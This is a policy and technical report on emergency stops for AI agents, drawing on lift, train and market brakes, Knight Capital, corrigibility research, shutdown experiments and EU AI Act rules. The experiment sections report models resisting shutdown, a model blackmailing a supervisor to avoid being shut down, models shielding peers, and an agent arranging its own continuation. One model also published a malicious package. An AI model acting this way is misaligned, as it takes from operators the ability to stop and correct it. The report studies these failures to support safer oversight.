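| Systems covered | AI in control of designated critical infrastructure | AI in control of autonomous devices or critical infrastructure; in some accounts, AI in general | Any frontier model that an organisation uses |
| Who may use the brake | The infrastructure operator, with the data centre as a backup | Users, developers or cloud companies, depending on the account | An "authorized person", probably at the organisation using the model |
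| Where it works | In the application and in the data centre | At the companies running the models and in the cloud | In controls outside the model |
| Licensing | For data centres and the most capable models | No reported call for licences; government evaluators might sign off on models before release | None; industry standards |
| Main danger | Faulty AI causing physical harm on a large scale | Agents breaking into other people's systems, as well as failures in infrastructure | A trusted model making mistakes or falling to an attacker |

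As in 2023, Microsoft wanted people to be able to interrupt an AI system and to have a way to intervene that did not depend on the system working properly. The cloud brake that Smith described to the BBC closely resembles the data centre's backup brake in the white paper. Nadella's continuous tests of the whole system also have a precedent in the white paper, which called for regular tests in the place where an operator planned to use the AI.

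The largest change is in scope. The white paper covered a narrow class of infrastructure systems, while Nadella's version would apply even to an agent that only reads email or writes code, if it runs on a frontier model. This suits the incidents of 2026, which involved software rather than power stations. It also moves much of the work from a small number of infrastructure operators, under government supervision, to every organisation that uses a frontier model, many of which have little or no security staff.

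Nadella's assumption that the model is compromised is also new. It improves on the weakest part of the white paper, which used tests of early 2023 models to argue that those models could not get around a brake. Nadella's design depends less on limits to a model's abilities, but it still depends on controls that the model cannot break.

The main element missing from the 2026 design is licensing. Under the 2023 proposal, a regulator would have licensed the data centres and checked that operators tested their brakes. In October 2026 neither Smith nor Nadella is reported to have asked for licences, and Nadella did not propose any outside body to confirm that a company's brake works. Pre-release sign-off, which Smith called his most important measure, would give the government a role again, but at a different stage. An evaluator can examine a model before its release, but the brake depends on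 how each customer has connected that model to its own systems.

Microsoft also didn't specify in either year what should happen to the work a model was doing when someone stopped it. In 2023, it left open what would take over the pumps or the grid. Stopping one of Nadella's agents could leave a payment half-finished or a database partly changed.

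## How to stop an AI agent safely in the middle of a task

Smith defended his proposed AI safety brakes in 2023 by pointing to lifts and high-speed trains. Engineers who design such machines have to decide what condition the machine should be in once it has stopped, a question Microsoft left open. They aim for a safe state, in which neither the stopped system nor whatever it was controlling does further harm, and reaching that state is often harder than stopping.

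### Brakes on older machines

A lift's emergency brake works independently of the motor and computer that move the car. A rope attached to the car turns a device called a speed governor, so the governor responds to the car's real speed even if the computer has recorded a different one. In *Safe Electrical Design of Mine Elevator Control Systems*, a paper from the US mine safety agency, Thomas Barkand describes the governor's two stages. At about 115% of normal speed, it opens a switch that cuts power to the motor and applies the ordinary brake. At about 125%, its jaws grip the rope, and the halted rope pulls wedges on the car against the guide rails. Otis's *High rise safety systems* describes these wedges as the modern version of Elisha Otis's original brake.

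Barkand added that a lift run by a microprocessor still needs a hardwired circuit that can apply the brake, so that a software fault cannot disable it. This resembles Nadella's rule that the controls on a model must sit outside the model. But the governor also has its own source of information, which an alarm would lack if it relied on an AI agent's reports of its own progress.

Train brakes are fail-safe because they need air pressure to stay off. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each car carries a reservoir of air. If a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, the pressure in the pipe drops suddenly and every car uses its stored air to apply its brakes. If the brakes instead needed pressure from the pipe to come on, a burst hose would disable them. An organisation could copy the fail-safe design by giving an agent permission to act for only a few seconds at a time,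 with a separate monitor renewing it. If the monitor crashed, the agent would soon have to stop, whereas an agent that runs until it receives a stop command would carry on.

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists the three kinds of stop for industrial machines in the international standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt before removing power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine halts. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks".

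For an AI agent, a category 0 stop would mean cancelling all its access at once. In a category 1 stop, other software would bring the agent's work to a safe point before its access is cancelled. A pause that leaves the agent's passwords and permissions active is closer to category 2, which may be fine for a routine check but is a poor choice if an attacker may have taken over the agent. The designer has to choose the category for each task in advance, because an operator will not have time to work it out in an emergency.

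US stock markets halt trading at published trigger points. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% in a day before 3:25 p.m., all trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide for investors, also describes a brake for single shares. If a share's price moves to the edge of a set band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

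Stock markets halt trading when prices fall past preset limits, so nobody has to diagnose the fall or argue during a panic about whether to halt. A company could set limits for an agent in the same way, with a short pause at the first limit and a full stop at the last. The drawback is that a market-wide halt also stops traders who have done nothing wrong.

### From noticing trouble to starting again

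To stop an agent safely, people or software have to notice a problem, decide to stop, interrupt the agent and bring its work to a safe state. Somebody then has to repair the damage and decide when the agent can start again. A brake can fail at any of these steps, and the button or command that most people imagine only interrupts the agent.

Trouble is harder to detect in an AI agent than in a lift, because no single measurement is as useful a warning as a lift's speed. A company can set limits on an agent's actions, its spending or its attempts to reach unfamiliar systems, but these catch only the kinds of trouble that somebody foresaw. Lifts, Smith's favourite example, have had the same problem. The wedges on a lift car grip only on the way down, but the counterweight is heavier than a lightly loaded car, so if the ordinary brake fails, the car can accelerate upwards. Barkand's *Elevator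 Safety* reported at least 18 cases in five years of lifts hitting the top of the shaft.

Barkand blamed the American lift code of the 1920s, whose writers concentrated on describing the devices then available and forgot to name the hazards those devices were meant to prevent. In 1990, Canada's code instead listed the possible failures and dangers, set basic performance criteria and let manufacturers choose the device. A law that simply required AI systems to have a "brake" could repeat the American mistake.

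The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. If a governor's rope breaks, the lift keeps running normally, so Barkand recommended a second device to check that the governor is turning whenever the car moves. An agent's monitor needs a similar check, because a lack of alarms could mean either that the agent is behaving well or that the monitor has stopped working.

The decision to stop an agent can take too long if the person who sees the problem has no authority to act. A night-shift worker may look for a manager before halting a system that earns the company money. Requiring approval prevents some needless stops but takes time. Makers of industrial machines face the same trade-off when they put a protective collar around a stop button to prevent accidental presses. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015) advises that the collar must not make the button harder to reach,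 because a split-second reaction may be crucial. Full collars are unacceptable in principle, though a maker could use tests to show that a particular one is suitable. A company that wants two managers to approve every emergency stop should have to show that they can do it in time.

Even a prompt decision is useless if the stop command has no effect. On 28 March 1994, four miners in southern Ohio rode a lift to the bottom of a shaft, where it reversed and accelerated towards the surface. Two of them repeatedly hit the emergency stop button, but the lift kept going. It struck the top of the shaft at an estimated 2,400 feet per minute, four times its normal speed, and the miners suffered broken vertebrae and ribs. Barkand noted that many lifts of this general type had only the ordinary brake to stop them when they went too fast. He recommended a backup that uses the motor as a generator to slow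 the lift. In tests with the ordinary brake disabled, the backup kept lifts below half their normal speed.

A model might resist a stop command, but the command can also fail when the model doesn't resist. It might go to a harness that has frozen, or halt the model while its earlier requests are still waiting in a queue. Cancelling the agent's credentials at the systems it acts on would give the operator a second way to stop it.

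A safe state also has to last. On the night of 5 July 2013, a train carrying crude oil stood on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic with one engine running. The engine caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada noted that they had followed the railway's instructions and that the shutdown put out the fire. But with no engine running, air slowly leaked from the brake system, and the force holding the train weakened. A slow leak, unlike a burst hose, does not trigger the emergency brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people. Switching off an AI agent that keeps a reservoir at the right level could similarly look harmless until the water overflowed.

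To repair any damage the agent caused, people need a record of what it did and in what order. They can restore a deleted file from a backup fairly easily. But if the agent changed a shop's prices, restoring the old ones would not undo the sales made in the meantime. Reversing everything could also erase work employees have done since.

After stopping an agent, people may be tempted to restart it too soon. Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. Barkand wanted a trained person to reset a stopped lift by hand, because a lift that resets itself can keep tripping its safety devices without anyone learning of the fault. He also warned that mechanics who used a wire to bypass a tripped switch sometimes bypassed other safety devices by accident or left the wire in place. Similarly, someone in a hurry to restart an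 agent could give it broader permissions to get past an error and forget to remove them.

### An example from an electricity network

In this invented example, an AI agent operates switching equipment on a regional electricity network, taking 30 actions a minute, and starts to act on a faulty reading. The control room needs four minutes to notice, five to decide and one to stop the agent. In those ten minutes the agent takes 300 actions. An automatic cutoff that stopped the agent after 12 seconds would limit it to six.

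A faster stop button would make little difference, because even if it worked instantly, the agent would still take 270 actions while people noticed the problem and decided what to do. The number of actions is only a rough guide to the harm, though, since a single wrong switch could cut off a hospital while hundreds of small adjustments might do no damage.

Suppose the automatic trip goes off while the agent is changing how a district gets its power. Two lines supply the district. The agent has just disconnected the first for maintenance and needs two more seconds to connect a third. Until then, the second line has to carry the whole load, which it can do for 15 minutes before it overheats. If the trip simply cuts the agent off, nobody connects the third line. The network's protective equipment eventually disconnects the second line to prevent damage, and the district loses power.

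Letting the agent finish could be unsafe because the agent may be the source of the fault. A safer design would block its commands and give control to ordinary software that follows a plan engineers wrote in advance. The software could reconnect the first line or connect the third, and then alert the operator. Engineers would need a plan for every kind of switching job, which could be a lot of work. They could reduce it by letting the agent start only jobs that already had a plan.

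Automatic trips also go off when nothing is wrong. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *D* the harm that an immediate stop prevents when the alarm is real, and *F* the harm that a needless stop causes. Stopping automatically does more good than harm on average if

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If one alarm in 20 is real, *D* has to be more than 19 times *F*. An abrupt cut-off that could black out a district might fail this test, while a smooth handover to ordinary software might pass easily because a needless handover does little harm. Engineers can therefore make the trip more sensitive if they make the stop gentler.

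The formula omits how false alarms affect people. Operators who see 19 false alarms for every real one may start to ignore the trip or disconnect it. A two-stage design like the lift governor's would help. It would briefly hold new actions at the first warning and make a full handover if the trouble continued. But the engineers would still have to estimate *p*, and for a new kind of agent they would have few past failures to go on.

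### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a real failure of this sort on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, investigated the automated program that Knight used to send customers' orders to exchanges. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

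In the days before the failure, Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so orders with that setting started the old function when they reached the eighth server. The function had originally used a counter to stop once it had filled an order. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the function, which no longer stopped when an order was filled.

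The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Beginning about an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop the orders. The monitoring program did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and its figures lagged behind events on such a busy day.

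Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Its technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading, although they didn't need to understand the fault to disconnect it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. This would have made sense if the new code had been to blame, but it made the losses worse. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

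One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic stop that shut down certain strategies when they passed a set limit, so the firm knew how to build one. It had also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a different system used test data in live trading and cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly review its other controls. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, much less than its trading loss.

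The router was ordinary software, so the case doesn't show how often AI agents will fail like this. Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop it, even though this was in some ways an easy case for an emergency brake. The router followed fixed rules and did nothing to avoid being stopped, and Knight had both the authority and a strong financial reason to shut it down.

### What a brake cannot reach

Some risks remain even with a brake that works perfectly. The Machinery Regulation treats an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, and does not require one on machines where it would not reduce the risk.

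A brake cannot undo what an agent has already done. Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares after its router stopped. When Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public repository, stopping the model would not have removed the package or any copies that programmers had already downloaded. A company can reduce this risk by having its agents work on a draft or test copy where possible, and by delaying irreversible actions. For instance, holding outgoing payments for an hour gives people time to cancel them. Human approval, which Dally suggested, would help with the most dangerous actions, and the prompt notice that Smith wanted would help outsiders whom an agent had already harmed.

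A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so stopping one agent may leave others running with the same fault. The stopped agent may also have started other agents or scheduled tasks that continue without it. The Machinery Regulation requires the emergency stop on a group of machines that work together to also halt related equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous. To do the same for AI agents, an organisation would need an up-to-date list of what is running, who started it and which credentials it uses. It could then cancel the credentials of a whole group at once.

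Withdrawing the model from every customer might be right if the fault were in the model, but it would also interrupt customers whose agents were working properly, some of whom might be running hospitals or power networks. Each of these customers would need its own safe state. The person using the brake therefore has to choose how much to stop as well as when. The list will not help with a copy running on a machine that nobody has listed. Limiting an agent's network access can make such copies less likely, and a cloud company may be able to find and stop one on its own machines.

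Developers have the least control over open-weight models because they cannot recall downloaded copies or shut them down remotely. Organisations that use these models can still install outside controls like Nadella's. A power network operator could, for example, put the same trip on a downloaded model as on one it rents.

None of these brakes would stop somebody who deliberately misuses a downloaded model on their own computers. The systems that person attacks would need their own defences, such as security checks that reject unauthorised commands from a person or a model. The developer would have to act before publishing the model to prevent the misuse.

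## Whether an AI system will accept being stopped

An AI agent pursues a task and can find its own ways of completing it. Some of those ways may involve avoiding a stop, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. A lift, by contrast, has no goal for its brake to interfere with, and Knight's router did nothing to keep itself running.

### Why a task can be a reason to avoid a stop

Suppose an AI system chooses whichever action it expects to best achieve its goal, and its goal is to fetch coffee. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the system is more likely to succeed if it stays on. If it can easily prevent a shutdown, perhaps by disabling the off switch or misleading the person who controls it, its best plan includes doing so. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, so researchers call staying on an "instrumentally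 convergent" goal, meaning one that is useful for many different ends.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this proves as much as people think. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that a system may have several goals, and one that also gives weight to people's wishes could lose more by defying them than it gains by getting the coffee. He adds that arguments about human extinction need the stronger conclusion that systems would resist being stopped even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so that conclusion needs extra premises about what the system values and how much. This seems right, but an emergency brake also has to work in much smaller emergencies. A system that ignored a stop only when it saw little harm in carrying on could still have caused Knight's $460 million loss.

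### Corrigibility

In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford named the property that a stoppable system needs. Their paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. The system must not manipulate or deceive its creators, and it must tolerate their attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help. It should repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

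Rewarding a system for shutting down does not achieve this. Suppose it expects 10 points from finishing its task and earns a fixed number of points for shutting down when its programmers press a button. If shutting down earns 2 points, the system gains by keeping them away from the button. If shutting down earns 50, the system gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues proved a general version of both results. At exactly 10 points the system is indifferent, which removes both incentives but gives it no reason to keep the button working.

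They also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the system would still gain from influencing its programmers and would look for ways to do so that the penalties' wording did not cover. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. None of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

### What "safely interruptible" means

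A system can also learn to avoid being stopped without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then someone shuts the robot down and takes it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

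They let an interruption temporarily override the robot's actions, while the robot learned as if no interruption would happen again. They called a system safely interruptible if interruptions do not bias its behaviour in the long run. They proved that one standard learning method, Q-learning, already has this property. Q-learning values an action by the best move available afterwards, even if the robot does not make that move, so a forced stop does not make going outside look worse. A related method called Sarsa uses the move the robot actually makes next, so stops can distort its learning, but a simple change fixes this. They also showed that an idealised learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, could be made safely interruptible.

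The proofs assume that the designers have specified the right rewards. For Q-learning and Sarsa, they also assume that the robot can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action indefinitely. The button must sometimes have no effect so that the robot can explore enough, although the chance of this shrinks towards zero over time. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, but not in an emergency brake on a power grid. The proofs also do not cover a language model that reads about its coming shutdown in an email and reasons about a stop it has never experienced.

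### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looked for a design that would give a system a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot's only aim is to benefit a person, but it is unsure of *U*, the amount a proposed action would help or harm her. The robot can act immediately, without giving her a chance to switch it off, which is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values of *U* weighted by their probabilities. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving her free to switch it off.

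A rational person who knows *U* allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the robot off if *U* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the same average with every negative value replaced by zero. Without her, the robot can do no better than the larger of E[*U*] and 0. Its gain from waiting is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The gain is never negative, because she blocks the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both kinds of outcome.

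Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she would block the harmful action. The robot gains 4 by leaving its switch alone.

People make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

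0.8 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.2 × 20 × *q* = 8 − 12*q*.

At *q* = 1/3 this falls to 4, the same as the value of acting without her, so the gain disappears. If she errs more often than that, the robot expects to serve her better by acting without her.

The more confident a robot is, the less reason it has to wait for a person who makes mistakes. If it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99 instead of 0.8, it gains nothing from waiting once the person overseeing it errs about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain of *U* has reason to wait only for someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that bypassing a person could sometimes be right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But a system that wrongly judged its operators to be as unreliable as toddlers would also conclude that it should bypass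 them.

### Objections to the game

The result shows that a system with a goal can still have a reason to accept a stop, but not that today's language models have that reason. Developers do not build these models to estimate *U* and choose the action with the highest expected value, so nobody can look up a model's *q* and predict whether it will stop. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems usually behave as though their goals are settled, in which case they would lack the uncertainty the result depends on. It also acknowledges the rival view that training could make a model reliably corrigible by rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance.

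Even a system that is uncertain about what people want may not let them stop it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that it might not value learning what they want, or might not be sure of learning it correctly. Soares and colleagues raised a similar worry before the off-switch game existed. They imagined a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, without knowing what produces it. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it would not doubt the goal itself.

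The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running old code on the new system fails harmlessly and scores −1, while running new code on the old system crashes the computer and scores −5.

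If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even though both want the same result and she makes no errors, the best plan sometimes has the assistant act without asking her. The problem would disappear if they shared everything they knew, but Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make the assistant defer less. Operators of AI agents are often in the user's position, since an agent may have read thousands of files that they have not.

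The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training a system to have no preference between running for a short time and a long time, so that it gains nothing by prolonging its run. This design does not rely on uncertainty. Researchers have trained simple agents to behave this way while collecting coins in a small grid world. Thorstad objects that such an agent chooses randomly between a short run and a long one even when the long one would collect far more coins. A company might accept that loss of performance in a power station but not in an office assistant.

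### Experiments with language models

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the best-known test in 2025. It gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

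Models also resisted more when Palisade moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the interruption of AI agents. They did so even though developers usually put their most authoritative instructions in the system prompt, a standing text that comes before anything the user writes.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the result. The models had been told to finish a task and to allow shutdown, but not clearly which came first. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to give shutdown priority and explain how to comply, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. It did not return when they told the models that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied when the shutdown request came after they had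 finished the maths.

This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models, but weaker evidence against the coffee argument, which only requires a system to put its task ahead of stopping. The dispute matters because a clearer prompt can correct a goal that came from the prompt, but may not correct one that came from training. An operator in an emergency also has to work with whatever instructions somebody wrote beforehand. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which nobody would be harmed, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

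Other experiments put models under more pressure. In one that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. University of California researchers found that models sometimes acted to protect other models from shutdown, which Fortune (2026) reported as "peer preservation". This matters for any company that uses one model to watch another. Models seem to resist less under ordinary conditions. *The Law of Stop* reports that in a test built from realistic, harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the rarest motives for misaligned behaviour, at roughly 16%.

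### Results from October 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of whether AI models comply with a request to stop. It inserted such a request into recordings of software work and tested how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. In 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real programmers.

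The researchers also ran a smaller test with no signature check, and another in which they hid a false request to stop in the files a model was reading, so the model was wrong to stop. The table gives results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
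| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, some models that readily stopped for their operator also stopped for an impostor. An attacker could use this to shut down a company's agents, so a model that always stops is not necessarily safe. Fable 5 rejected nearly all the false requests, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones until it could tell the two apart.

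In the sessions with real programmers, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request to stop was genuine, so doubt about who sent it does not explain every failure. Some models prioritized the task or submitting nearly finished work. After a warning about its computing budget with an instruction to stop, Kimi responded that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, the model neither stopped nor openly refused or postponed stopping in 77% of the non-compliant responses, so an operator waiting for a refusal would miss most of them.

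The rates for the best models are low, but a brake may have to stop many agents at once. If 1,000 agents each had a 0.3% chance of carrying on, about three would. Biyani and colleagues also tested only how models responded to a request they had already received, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. All the goals came from the recorded tasks, so the results show little about goals a model might have acquired in training.

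A case inside OpenAI shows why the time before a stop matters. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, an internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It wrote handover notes, warned the researcher, asked for a missing access key and moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider this misaligned, but said that a model preparing for its own shutdown could make other incidents worse. The assistant was arguably being helpful, but in an emergency an operator would not want a suspect agent to arrange its own continuation.

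### Which brakes need the model's cooperation

A stop request written into a model's conversation works only if the model cooperates by reading the request, accepting it as genuine and putting it ahead of the task. Microsoft's draft rule against resisting shutdown also depends on the model's cooperation, as does a controlled stop in which the agent brings its own work to a safe point. If a second model operates the brake, the company needs that model's cooperation instead.

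Some ways of stopping an AI system do not require the model to agree. These include halting the harness, cancelling credentials, cutting power in the data centre, letting a permission expire and handing over to ordinary software. These designs fit Nadella's assumption that a model is compromised. They also let ordinary software check who sent the stop command, so the model does not have to judge whether it is genuine.

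Emergency brakes work only if the model cannot reach the controls. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, because a more capable one might get past limits that had looked solid.

Any brake that a person must trigger also depends on what that person knows. An agent that cannot tamper with the brake might still write a reassuring progress report, and an operator with no other source of information might then decide not to use the brake.

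## Legal duties to provide a stop and report incidents

Smith wanted binding rules on all three duties he described to the BBC: to provide a brake, report incidents, and notify anyone whose systems an AI agent had entered.

These duties apply at different times. After Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, a brake could have limited further harm, and a notice to programmers could have prompted them to delete their copies. A report to an authority would not have helped anyone that day, but other companies could have used it to check whether their own test environments were cut off from the internet.

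The duties also support each other. A company that must notify victims needs records of whose systems its agent touched, and an operator needs the same records to decide how much to stop. Reports then show which brakes failed and why. The duties can conflict, though, because a technician who wipes a machine to stop an agent may destroy the evidence. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the company to inform the authorities before it investigates a serious incident in a way that alters the system and could hide the causes.

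### How far the comparison with milk and washing machines holds

European food law has combined three similar duties since 2002. Under Article 19 of the General Food Law, a dairy that has reason to believe its milk is unsafe must withdraw it from the market and inform the authorities. If the milk may have reached consumers, the dairy must also tell them the reason for the withdrawal.

Dairies also have something closer to an emergency brake. In the usual American process, a pasteuriser heats flowing milk to 72°C and holds it there for at least 15 seconds. If the milk is too cool or the valve controlling its flow loses power, the valve sends the milk back to be heated again. Smith's milk carton example therefore supports his call for an emergency brake better than it would if dairies only inspected finished cartons.

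American manufacturers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. In November 2016, Samsung recalled about 2.8 million washing machines after 733 reports of violent shaking or detached lids, which had caused nine injuries. One owner with a shaking machine could not have known that hundreds of others had the same problem. Incident reports are useful for AI for a similar reason, since thousands of companies may run the same model and can learn from a near miss at one of them.

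The standards themselves are harder to copy for AI agents. There is no single measurement to check, like the temperature of milk in a dairy, and each customer sets up an agent differently, whereas a washing machine does much the same job in every home.

A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to recall than an appliance. The developer can withdraw it in minutes, while Samsung had to reach washing machines in millions of homes. But recall notices for food and appliances go mainly to buyers, and the owner of a system that an AI agent breaks into may not be a customer of the company responsible.

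### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a requirement similar to the brake Smith called for. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its maker, to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

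This wording settles some matters that Microsoft left open in 2023. The provider must build the control into the system where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to take. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Requiring a night-shift worker to wake a manager before pressing the stop button would be hard to reconcile with that rule. However, Article 14 sets no maximum stopping time and applies its list of oversight abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so much depends on the technical standards that will supply the details.

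High-risk systems include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It is not clear whether this covers an AI that runs a power grid. The Act as adopted defines safety components to include those whose failure endangers people or property, which would seem to cover a grid controller. But an explanatory recital describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it and are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. The recital cannot override the definition, but a company could cite it to argue that its grid controller, the sort of system for which Smith first proposed a brake, is exempt.

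General-purpose agents are a larger gap in coverage. A coding agent does not count as high-risk just because it runs on a frontier model, so Article 14 would not have required a stop button for most of the systems in the summer's incidents.

The requirement is also not yet in force. It was due to apply to the uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed that date to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that companies could not reasonably comply before the supporting standards were ready. The Act also generally exempts systems put on the market before those dates unless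 their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private utility could therefore install a controller in 2027 and run it for years without the stop that Article 14 requires.

### What Europe counts as a serious incident

For high-risk systems, the Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental rights law; or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider normally has 15 days to report it to the national authority, but 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The Omnibus postponed these rules as part of the high-risk package.

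Since August 2025, a separate rule has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine these makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

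A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds reporting deadlines. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack or the model copying its own weights. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. The five-day rule fits the summer's intrusions better than the Act's own definition does, because nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. Companies could still dispute whether a brief intrusion during a test was "serious".

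### California's shutdown bill and the laws that followed

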